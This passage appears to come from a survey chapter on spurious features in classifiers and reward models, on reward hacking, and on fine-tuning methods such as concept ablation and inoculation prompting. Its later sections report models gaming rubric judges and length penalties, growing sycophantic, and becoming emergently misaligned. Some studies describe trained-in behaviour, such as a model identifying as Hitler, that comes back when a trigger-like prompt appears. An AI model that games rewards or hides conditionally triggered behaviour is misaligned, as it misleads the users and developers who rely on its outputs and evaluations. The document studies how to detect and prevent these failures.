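If the true rates were equal, a z this high would turn up about once in 6,000 tests, so the model almost certainly makes this mistake more often on pairs with a negation word. But the negation may not be the reason, because those pairs could also be longer or harder to judge. The size of z also doesn't measure how much the model relies on the cue. With 20,000 pairs in each group, rates of 16% and 15% would give a z of about 2.8 and pass the same test.

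To find out whether negation words cause the mistakes, the tester has to reword the pairs without them, for example by changing "She never ate lunch" to "She skipped lunch". The model originally called 60 of the 200 pairs contradictions. If that number falls to about 30 after the edits, the negation words explain the excess, but if it stays near 60, something else does.

### What the edits confirmed

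All ten cues passed the screening test on both BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. The edits then confirmed nine on BERT but only six on RoBERTa. The table shows five of the cues. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the cue is present.

| Cue | Label it suggests | Odds ratio | Change in that label's probability after removal | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
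| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

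The last cue had the strongest link with its label, but the edits did not confirm that the models use it. Ravuru and Srivastava think they don't. This is uncertain, because they tested this cue on only 27 edited pairs, and the average change was larger than for one of the cues they did confirm. They estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

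Correcting BERT with the confirmed cues raised its accuracy by up to 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on a separate test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap. One reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits across two tasks and found that 94 kept the correct label.

The method also produced ten cues for film reviews, such as "excellent" and "terrible". BERT did not seem to depend on any of the cues the researchers could test. But an edit that removes "excellent" while keeping the review positive has to leave or add other praise, so the result shows only that BERT does not need those particular words. It may still rely on other words of praise.

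For online comments, the edits confirmed that both models used all ten cues when judging whether a comment was toxic. Some cues were mentions of race or religion, which should not make a comment toxic. Insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, but they are arguably part of what toxicity means. Edits can show that a model uses a feature, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether it should.

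### Judging what belongs to an object

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, collected such judgements for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found the five internal features of a trained network that contributed most to each class, giving 5,000 class-feature pairs. The judgements for 232 classes came from an earlier study, and they hired 137 crowdworkers to judge the other 768.

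For each pair, a worker saw the five photographs that activated the feature most strongly. Each photograph came with a heatmap and an altered version that exaggerated whatever the feature responded to. The worker also saw a description of the class, then answered whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Workers gave a reason for their answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Five workers judged each pair, and the feature counted as spurious if most of them chose a separate object or the background.

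Of the 5,000 pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. Whether a feature was spurious depended on the class. For example, a feature that responded to flowers was part of the object for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. Some votes were close. For the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, two workers thought one feature focused on the animal and three thought it focused on the mountain or background.

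Workers earned $0.10 per answer, so the 19,200 answers for the 768 classes cost about $1,920. The labels let the researchers sort existing photographs by how strongly the spurious features appeared. All 89 models they tested were less accurate overall on photographs where those features were weakest. In a few classes the opposite was true, often because photographs with strong spurious features had the wrong label or contained several objects. It is therefore worth looking at the photographs themselves when accuracy differs between groups.

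Sorting photographs can also reveal links that nobody was looking for. Researchers use a set of celebrity portraits to study gender as a spurious feature for hair colour. Wang and colleagues found that skin colour was also a spurious feature for hair colour in that set.

Crowdworkers can tell an otter from the water around it, but asking whether a feature is part of the object would often give the wrong answer in medicine. Low bone density is part of the patient's body, so a crowdworker would probably accept it as evidence of pneumonia. A doctor would know that it mostly reflects age. She would also know that a catheter may be there because of treatment, and could say whether other hospitals use catheters in the same way. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a radiologist with twelve years of experience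 looked for such features in synthetic X-rays that showed what a model associated with each disease. Three radiologists then checked real X-rays and found the same features in many of them.

Experts could also check whether an edit is realistic. For example, removing a catheter from an image should not change the signs of pneumonia, and a radiologist is more likely than a crowdworker to notice if it does.

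### When a stand-in remains

Testing a model by changing only the named feature can miss its use of a correlated one. For example, a pneumonia model trained without the asthma column may use wheezing instead. Changing a patient's asthma status can't affect that model's prediction, so the model would pass the test whether or not it used wheezing.

To look for stand-ins, the modeller should keep the asthma column for testing and first check whether the remaining features can predict asthma. If even a flexible model cannot do this, a stand-in is unlikely. If one can, the pneumonia model could be using the same information, but this does not prove that it does.

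The next check compares predictions for otherwise similar patients with and without asthma. The modeller should match them on age, blood pressure and so on, but not on the suspected stand-ins. Matching on every feature would hide the problem, because a model gives the same prediction to patients with identical records. Suppose the average predicted risk is 7% for the asthmatic patients and 10% for the others. Clinicians expect asthma and wheezing to raise the risk, so the lower figure suggests that the model is still making the old error through a stand-in.

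Edits can then show which features are responsible, but the modeller may need to change several at once. Suppose a model lowers its predicted risk if a patient has either wheezing or chronic lung disease. For a patient with both, the prediction rises only when both are removed. Ravuru and Srivastava saw something similar with interjections in online comments. Removing interjections along with other cues clearly affected BERT's predictions, but removing only the interjections had no statistically significant effect. A joint edit measures the effect of the whole group of cues, so it can overstate the importance of any one of them.

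Test data that reverse the feature's link with the target can reveal whether the model relies on stand-ins that nobody thought to edit, provided that the stand-ins' links with the target reverse too. In the chest X-ray experiment by Makar and colleagues, for example, weakening the link between sex and pneumonia tested the model's reliance on every trace of sex in the images at once. Collecting the equivalent data for asthma would be unethical. A good result also applies only to the links that the new data break. For reward models, there is a proof that no fixed benchmark can certify a correction.

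## Specifying what a reward model may reward

Developers train a chatbot partly by having a *reward model* score its answers, so that the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. A reward model can rely on spurious features, as a pneumonia model can. For example, it may give long answers high scores because people often chose the longer answer in its training data. Domain experts then need to decide which properties of an answer should count.

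### Learning from comparisons

To make the training data, people or AI models look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores determines how likely one answer is to win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

An answer should be chosen over another 73% of the time if it scores one point higher, and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

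People's choices between answers don't show why they preferred one. If the more thorough answer is also the longer one in every comparison, a score based on length fits the data as well as a score based on thoroughness. Confidence can be mistaken for accuracy in the same way. Agreement with the user is a slightly different problem, because it may be a cause of people's choices. Even then, a developer who wants truthful answers doesn't want to reward it.

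The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β),

where β sets the strength of that penalty. With β = 0.5, a one-point advantage makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely, relative to its rival, as it was before.

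A spurious feature is more dangerous in a reward model than in a classifier. A classifier that relies on length makes mistakes on the texts it is given, but a reward model that does so changes what the language model writes, and may push it towards answers unlike any in the original comparisons. When the score rises while performance on the real objective gets worse, this is called *reward hacking*.

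### Penalising a feature by name

The obvious remedy is to name the feature and subtract it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this with length. They trained a small open-weight language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

where a token is a word or part of a word. They did four training runs for each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8. The researchers chose the feature themselves, without domain experts.

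| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The AUC measures how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so someone who checked only that and length would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

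Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which training exploits a feature correlated with the one that a correction removed from the reward. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and answers without hedges sound more confident. The experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that part of the accuracy was lost because shorter answers left the model less room to work out the facts. In either case, checking the length of the answers would not have revealed the problem.

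It is hard to predict which feature will take over. Sycophancy did not change significantly in Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment, although another of their analyses gave reason to think that a length penalty might encourage it. In that analysis, they studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after they adjusted for the model and the prompt.

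The researchers also retested a published method that adjusts a reward model's scores for length. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to many prompts were pooled. But reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt. After the correction, four of the five models scored shorter answers higher within prompts, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. On maths problems, all five scored longer answers higher. In one case, choosing answers by the corrected scores lowered accuracy on these problems by 3.6 points.

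### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by checking how often it ranks the better of two answers first. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can distinguish a real correction from a displaced one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses a simple example. Suppose that the learned reward is

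length + confidence + quality,

and that only quality should count. The correction removes length. In the test set, the three features are unrelated to one another. Four developers then use the same corrected reward model to train four different language models.

Rewarding length makes a language model write longer answers, and these bring along whatever else goes with length in that model's own writing. Removing the reward for length takes those side effects away. If each feature has variance 1 and β is 1, the correction therefore changes the trained model's average confidence and quality by

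−(correlation of length with confidence) and
−(correlation of length with quality).

The table follows the proof, except that it reverses the sign of the link with confidence so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
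| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so every test-set score is the same too. Adding test questions or features to check would not change this. The rows differ in how the features occur together in the answers each language model writes, and the test set does not contain those answers.

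There is a partial exception when the test answers come from the starting model itself. Testers can then weight the answers by exp(r / β) to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

Ranking tests also can't detect changes in the scale of a reward model's scores. Halving all the scores leaves every ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. A correction that changes the scale can therefore change the trained model without affecting the reward model's result on a ranking test.

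### Testing on the trained model's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a test that uses the reward model for its actual purpose:

1. Start from one language model and train it briefly with the original reward, then separately with the corrected one. A cheaper version generates several answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.
2. Compare the quality of the two sets of answers, using a judge that does not share the reward's criteria.
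3. Compare at least their length, confidence and sycophancy.
4. Repeat the test with a starting model from a different family.

They prove that the changes in true quality and in all the other spurious features are enough to distinguish the four results in the table. If quality falls, they suggest trying weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version does better, the full correction was too strong. If no version helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

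Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works, and none reports enough evidence to certify a successful correction. In five, the quality of the trained model's answers fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Another 12 report better answers from the trained model, but not what happened to the other spurious features. The remaining 13 do not measure the quality of the trained model's answers.

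Nobody can measure every spurious feature, however, so a good result shows only that the bias did not move to any of the features that were measured. An expert's list of forbidden features has the same limitation. A physician who bars length from a medical chatbot's reward may not think of confidence, and if she adds confidence, the model may learn to exploit something else. In the pneumonia records, a modeller could at least check the other 45 features for a stand-in for asthma, but there is no complete list of the ways an answer could raise its score.

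### Naming the attributes of a good answer

The alternative is to list what should count, as in a concept bottleneck model, so that nobody has to foresee how a model might cheat. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, base a method called CROME on this idea:

1. **Name the attributes.** A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the properties that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
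2. **Change one at a time.** The same model rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing the rest as little as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a training pair with a known winner.
3. **Create ties.** The researchers place two existing answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair gets the label "tie".
4. **Filter the pairs.** They keep those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
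5. **Train.** The new reward model learns from the original comparisons and the new pairs together.

For a pair with a winner, the loss is the usual one. For a tie, it is

−½ × [log P(A beats B) + log P(B beats A)],

which is smallest when the two scores are equal. Suppose that a reward model gives one point per 100 words, and that two answers about photosynthesis, one of them 200 words longer, now appear under a question about tax. The scores differ by two points, so the loss is 1.13, compared with 0.69 for equal scores. Giving length less weight reduces the loss, although nobody has named length as a problem.

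But the reward model could reduce this loss by giving all irrelevant answers the same score, while still rewarding length in relevant ones. To avoid this, Srivastava and colleagues tried another kind of tie, in which the language model rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one but kept its original style. This method depends on the rewrite being accurate. It gave the best results on reworded test items, while ties made with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Both kinds of tie worked better than using none.

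In one comparison on RewardBench, an ordinary reward model picked the better answer 81.2% of the time. An earlier method, which also adds answers written for other questions, reached 82.5%, and CROME reached 87.8%. CROME also did better than the other two on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that leave the meaning unchanged. But its accuracy fell by about 20% from the original items to the reworded ones, slightly less than the earlier method's 21.5% drop, so most of its advantage on the reworded items came from its higher accuracy on the originals.

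Srivastava and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best of 32 answers to each prompt. GPT-4 rated CROME's choice better in 45% of cases and the earlier method's better in 22%, with ties in the rest. This is closer to the test Lamparth and colleagues recommend, because it evaluates the answers the reward model selects. But a win rate does not show whether those answers were also longer or more confident.

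No human expert named the attributes or wrote the pairs, and the original comparisons also came from AI feedback. A domain expert could name the attributes instead, and might include one that a general-purpose model would miss, such as whether advice about a drug takes the patient's other medicines into account.

### Splitting the representation without a list

*CausalRM* does not need a list of either kind. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, take a language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer and split it into two parts, one "causal" and one "non-causal". The reward depends only on the causal part. Three other terms in the training loss shape the split:

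- A limit on how much information the causal part can hold, so that it keeps only what helps to predict people's choices.
- A second predictor that tries to predict those choices from the non-causal part. Training pushes the representation to make this predictor fail.
- A requirement that the two parts together can reproduce the original representation, so that the model cannot simply throw information away.

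The aim resembles the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues, but nobody has to label spurious features. The dialogue experiments used human preferences between chatbot answers as training data, and no domain expert specified which features were causal.

This means that the preference data determine which features can affect the reward. If longer answers won 70% of the comparisons, length would help predict people's choices, so training would push it out of the non-causal part. Since the two parts must together reproduce the original, length would tend to end up in the causal part, where it can affect the reward. The limit on information counteracts this only if length adds little to what the other features already predict. Yang and colleagues report that the method reduced sensitivity to length and sycophancy and improved on earlier reward models in maths and dialogue. But it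 cannot recognise a feature that people consistently reward but shouldn't. CROME at least starts from a statement of what a good answer is, although a language model wrote that statement.

### Turning experts' criteria into a reward

Experts can state what should count much more precisely in a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a weight for each. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, has a separate rubric for each one, written by physicians. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard way to turn its decisions into a reward:

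reward = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights,

with anything below 0 counted as 0. Faults have negative weights. Here is an invented rubric for a message from someone who has had chest pain for an hour:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises calling an ambulance | 4 |
| Lists other warning signs | 2 |
| Asks about medical history | 2 |
| Explains possible causes | 2 |
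| States a diagnosis as certain | −3 |

An answer that only advises calling an ambulance scores 0.4. One that omits this advice but does everything else on the list and avoids the fault scores 0.6. Training would favour the second answer, although it leaves out the most important advice. The physician could give the ambulance criterion a larger weight, or group criteria so that an answer earns their reward only if it meets all of them.

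Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on automatically generated rubrics for medical and scientific questions. They used the physicians' criteria from HealthBench only as an outside check. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used a panel of three more capable models to catch the judges' mistakes. The panel's members agreed with human graders in medicine and science about as well as human graders agree with each other.

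A wrong credit in the table is a criterion that the judge newly marked as met but all three panel members rejected.

| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Share of new credits that were wrong, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
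| Share of new credits that were wrong, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| HealthBench score of the medical model | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | 0.316 and still rising at the end |

An agreement rate of 83% may be less acceptable than it sounds, because training concentrates on the cases where the judge gives credit wrongly. In 36% of these cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the specific one. Experts could make the first kind of mistake less likely by writing criteria that each test only one thing.

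The weak judge's scores kept rising, so they gave no reason to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no panel. They had the trained model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how probable the same answers were when it could not. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

### What a rubric leaves out

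A better judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

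The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only about 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria for inclusion to meeting 42.5%, but their score on the criteria for correctness or omission fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and made more false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding more penalties would prevent the decline. The judgement that the answers got worse also comes from language models, not physicians.

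Having experts write the rubric reduces this imbalance but does not remove it. In HealthBench, 76% of the weight is for things an answer should contain, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same disagreement there between judging with and without the rubric. A rubric has to cover both the facts that a good answer needs and the ways an answer could mislead a patient, but a physician can list the facts much more easily than all the ways to mislead.

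Experts may also disagree about how to apply the criteria. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same answers with a shared rubric. Their inter-rater reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement. Interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical approaches, so averaging the ratings could produce a compromise that none of the psychiatrists would endorse.

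Several recent methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a model begins to exploit those biases.

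The proof about fixed test sets also applies to rubric scores, so a revised rubric, like a length penalty, needs to be tested on the trained model's own answers. The judges saw the decline in the medical answers only when they put the rubric aside, so experts who review a trained model should read at least some of its answers without the rubric.

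## Blocking an unwanted concept while fine-tuning a language model

Developers fine-tune a language model by training it further on examples of a new task. If the examples all share a spurious link, the model can learn that link along with the task. Text has no column for gender or tone that a modeller could delete.

Domain experts can specify what the model should ignore. They can review readable features that researchers have extracted from the model's internal activity and reject the irrelevant ones, or they can describe the unwanted pattern in a sentence, which the developer adds to the training prompts. Unlike fine-tuning on written explanations, neither approach requires a reason for every label.

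### Splitting internal activity into readable features

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more properties than it has numbers to store them in. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few features, chosen from a much larger set:

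activations = f₁ × v₁ + f₂ × v₂ + … + constant + error

Each v is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and f is how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises

size of the error + λ × Σ |f|,

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activations while leaving most features at zero. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, cited here as *Position* (2025), calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The training loss does not require this, so someone has to look at each feature to find out.

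In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a small language model, Pythia-70M. To interpret a feature, they read the passages that activated it most and checked which words became more or less likely when they set it to zero. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN". The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained, and nobody can inspect that part (the error term) in the same way.

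### Removing the features that a person rejects

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT, which they tested on professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Reweighting could not have helped, because there were no exceptions. The classifier was a weighted sum of Pythia's activations, averaged over each biography. SHIFT then takes four steps:

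1. **Find the features that matter.** The effect of a feature is the classifier's loss with the feature set to zero, minus its ordinary loss. The researchers used gradients to estimate this for all the features, and kept the 67 with the largest effects.
2. **Judge each feature.** They examined the 67 features themselves and rejected 55 as irrelevant to profession.
3. **Remove the rejected features.** They set these to zero whenever the classifier ran.
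4. **Retrain if necessary.** They fitted the classifier again on the same biased biographies, with the rejected features still removed.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the third step changes a prediction. Suppose that in a male nurse's biography, the nursing feature adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "nurse" and a feature for male pronouns subtracts 2.5. The total is −1, so the classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 27%. Without the pronoun feature, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 82%.

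The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Match with gender" is the percentage of predictions that match what gender alone would suggest, so 50% means no link between prediction and gender.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Rejected features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
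| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After the classifier was retrained on biased data, its predictions matched gender slightly less often, so the researchers had probably removed most of the information about gender. If much of it had remained, the classifier could have gone back to using it, since gender still predicted every training label.

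The researchers' judgements worked about as well as having balanced data. When they instead used the balanced set to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, removing those features also gave 88.5% accuracy on profession. The same approach with 55 of Pythia's ordinary neurons gave only 75.5%, and the researchers could interpret hardly any of the neurons by reading text.

SHIFT is meant to work even if nobody knows in advance what the spurious feature is. The experiment is a weak test of this, because the people judging the features had created the link with gender themselves.

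### A comparison on larger models

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares SHIFT with the researchers' own method, CircuitLasso, which finds the important features with less computation. CircuitLasso fits a classifier directly to the autoencoder's features, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and ranks the features by the size of their weights. The researchers then picked the gender-related ones by hand. The table shows accuracy in predicting profession on the balanced test set.

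| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |

On the Gemma models, removing features helped little until the researchers retrained the classifier. Before retraining, the rate at which its predictions matched gender had already fallen to between 50% and 53%, so the remaining mistakes were not mainly due to gender. The original classifier probably gave little weight to evidence about profession, because gender was enough to get every training label right. Removing gender leaves those weights unchanged, so the classifier has to be retrained to correct them.

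The advantage over a concept bottleneck also shrank as the models got larger. In the original SHIFT study, the bottleneck needed only 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation". On Gemma-2-9B, the bottleneck came within about two points of the best result. When an expert can easily list what the model should use, reviewing dozens of internal features may not be worth the effort.

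CircuitLasso took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times exclude the manual work of interpreting features, which would probably cost more if a physician did it.

### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT removes features from a classifier that has already learned to use them. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* removes them while the language model is still learning. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept, each list of activations h becomes

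h − (h · v) × v,

where h · v measures how far h points along v. For example, if h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Later layers then receive nothing along that direction, so training cannot reward the model for using it.

Someone first has to choose the directions. Candidates can come from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The researchers interpreted each candidate by reading the text that activated it most. They used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts, so they needed no examples of the unwanted behaviour.

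*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on two tasks in which every training example fitted both the intended rule and an unwanted one. In the first, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun for a sentence and ignore a link between gender and profession. The method completely removed the model's reliance on this link. In the second, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, and the model had to learn which one to ignore. The method succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of this task.

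The method failed, for example, when one question was about whether a verb agreed with its subject and the other was about pronouns. The researchers had trouble finding separate features for the two topics. An expert may know exactly which concept the model should ignore, but the method works only if the model represents that concept separately from the one it needs.

A later version, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, added a third task. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as advising a user to hurt themselves. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Some of the directions the researchers chose to remove responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. Removing the chosen directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at writing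 insecure code, the task it was trained on. With principal components, the reduction was 18-fold in one model and sixfold in another. Autoencoder features worked less well on this task but better on the other two.

To check whether the method worked simply by making the model learn less, the researchers trained other models on fewer examples of insecure code. At the same level of code vulnerability, those models were much more misaligned than those trained with the method. Blocking directions the researchers chose by interpreting them also reduced misalignment more than blocking random or top-ranked directions. The comparison with random directions matters because in several experiments with marked words, random marks worked about as well as human ones.

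Even a well-chosen direction may miss part of the concept. The model can then learn the unwanted rule from that part, much as a pneumonia model can use wheezing in place of asthma. It might also learn a different unwanted rule that nobody thought to block, as happened when a length penalty made a chatbot more confident.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* needs no access to the model's internal features. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this link.

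Each prompt also listed the topics of the review, such as food or service, which made the link easier to learn. The researchers inoculated the model by adding sentences such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best of their six sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious link. In a second test, the misleading topic was food and the prompts did not list topics. Inoculation again did significantly better than the alternatives.

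Naming the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size in the ambiance test, worked much worse. Any extra sentence makes the training prompt differ from the test prompt, but only a correct description of the spurious feature gave the full benefit. So the method depends on someone knowing what that feature is.

Wichers and colleagues give a simple theory of why this works. Suppose that a trait, such as favouring reviews that mention ambiance, has a level from 0 to 100. Their approximation is

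change after training = k × (level in the training data − level the training prompt already produces),

where the change is measured with an ordinary prompt and k is how well the effect of training carries over to that prompt. The table uses invented numbers. The level is 10 before training and 90 in the training data, and k is 1.

| Training prompt | Level it produces before training | Level with an ordinary prompt after training |
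|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 90 |
| Names the wrong feature | 10 | 90 |
| Vaguely describes the right one | 30 | 70 |
| Clearly describes the right one | 80 | 20 |

If the prompt already makes the model favour ambiance, it has little left to learn from the data about favouring it. This suggests that prompts can be chosen by measuring how strongly each one produces the behaviour before any training. For the restaurant reviews, this measure had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the prompt worked, and in three other tests the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69.

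The same theory predicts that if the prompt also produces a wanted trait, the model will learn less of that trait too. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, and tried to inoculate it against playfulness. The model learned less playfulness, but it also failed to learn empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. When the answers were playful and brief, they could block brevity without losing much playfulness. An expert should therefore consider which other traits a description might produce.

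### Sensitive wording and hidden behaviour

Small changes in the wording of a training prompt can greatly change its effect. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on maths problems where the user's solution was always right, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this tendency, but the sentence was much less effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond". Training with prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong solutions.

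The researchers also noted that inoculation may weaken as training goes on. For some models, it increased the unwanted behaviour when a user asked for it.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) looked more closely at what happens when later prompts resemble the training prompt. It used training data that led models to identify as Hitler, with an inoculation prompt asking the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the twentieth century might. After training, none of the models identified as Hitler without that prompt, but 90% of answers did when it was included, and close paraphrases also produced high rates. A different inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers in general only from 11% to 6%, and some harmless-looking instructions raised the rate again.

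*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring the unwanted behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted this effect better than similarity in wording or meaning. An expert may therefore be unable to tell which prompts are risky by reading them. The result is a correlation, found in one family of models and for two behaviours.

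A training prompt is harder to repeat by accident if it uses an invented token instead of an English sentence. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained such a token and removed it before deployment so that users could not type it. This worked against reward hacking but failed against sycophancy and harassment. They concluded that the method leaves the behaviour in the model but keeps ordinary inputs from triggering it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, with a related method, three cues raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51. Telling the model that the training prompt did *not* apply often brought the behaviour back too.

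Some unwanted behaviours are also hard to elicit with a prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to make a model give bad medical advice or show emergent misalignment before training, perhaps because it refused harmful requests. According to the theory, prompts that fail to elicit a behaviour should inoculate poorly against it. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" produced more emergent misalignment.

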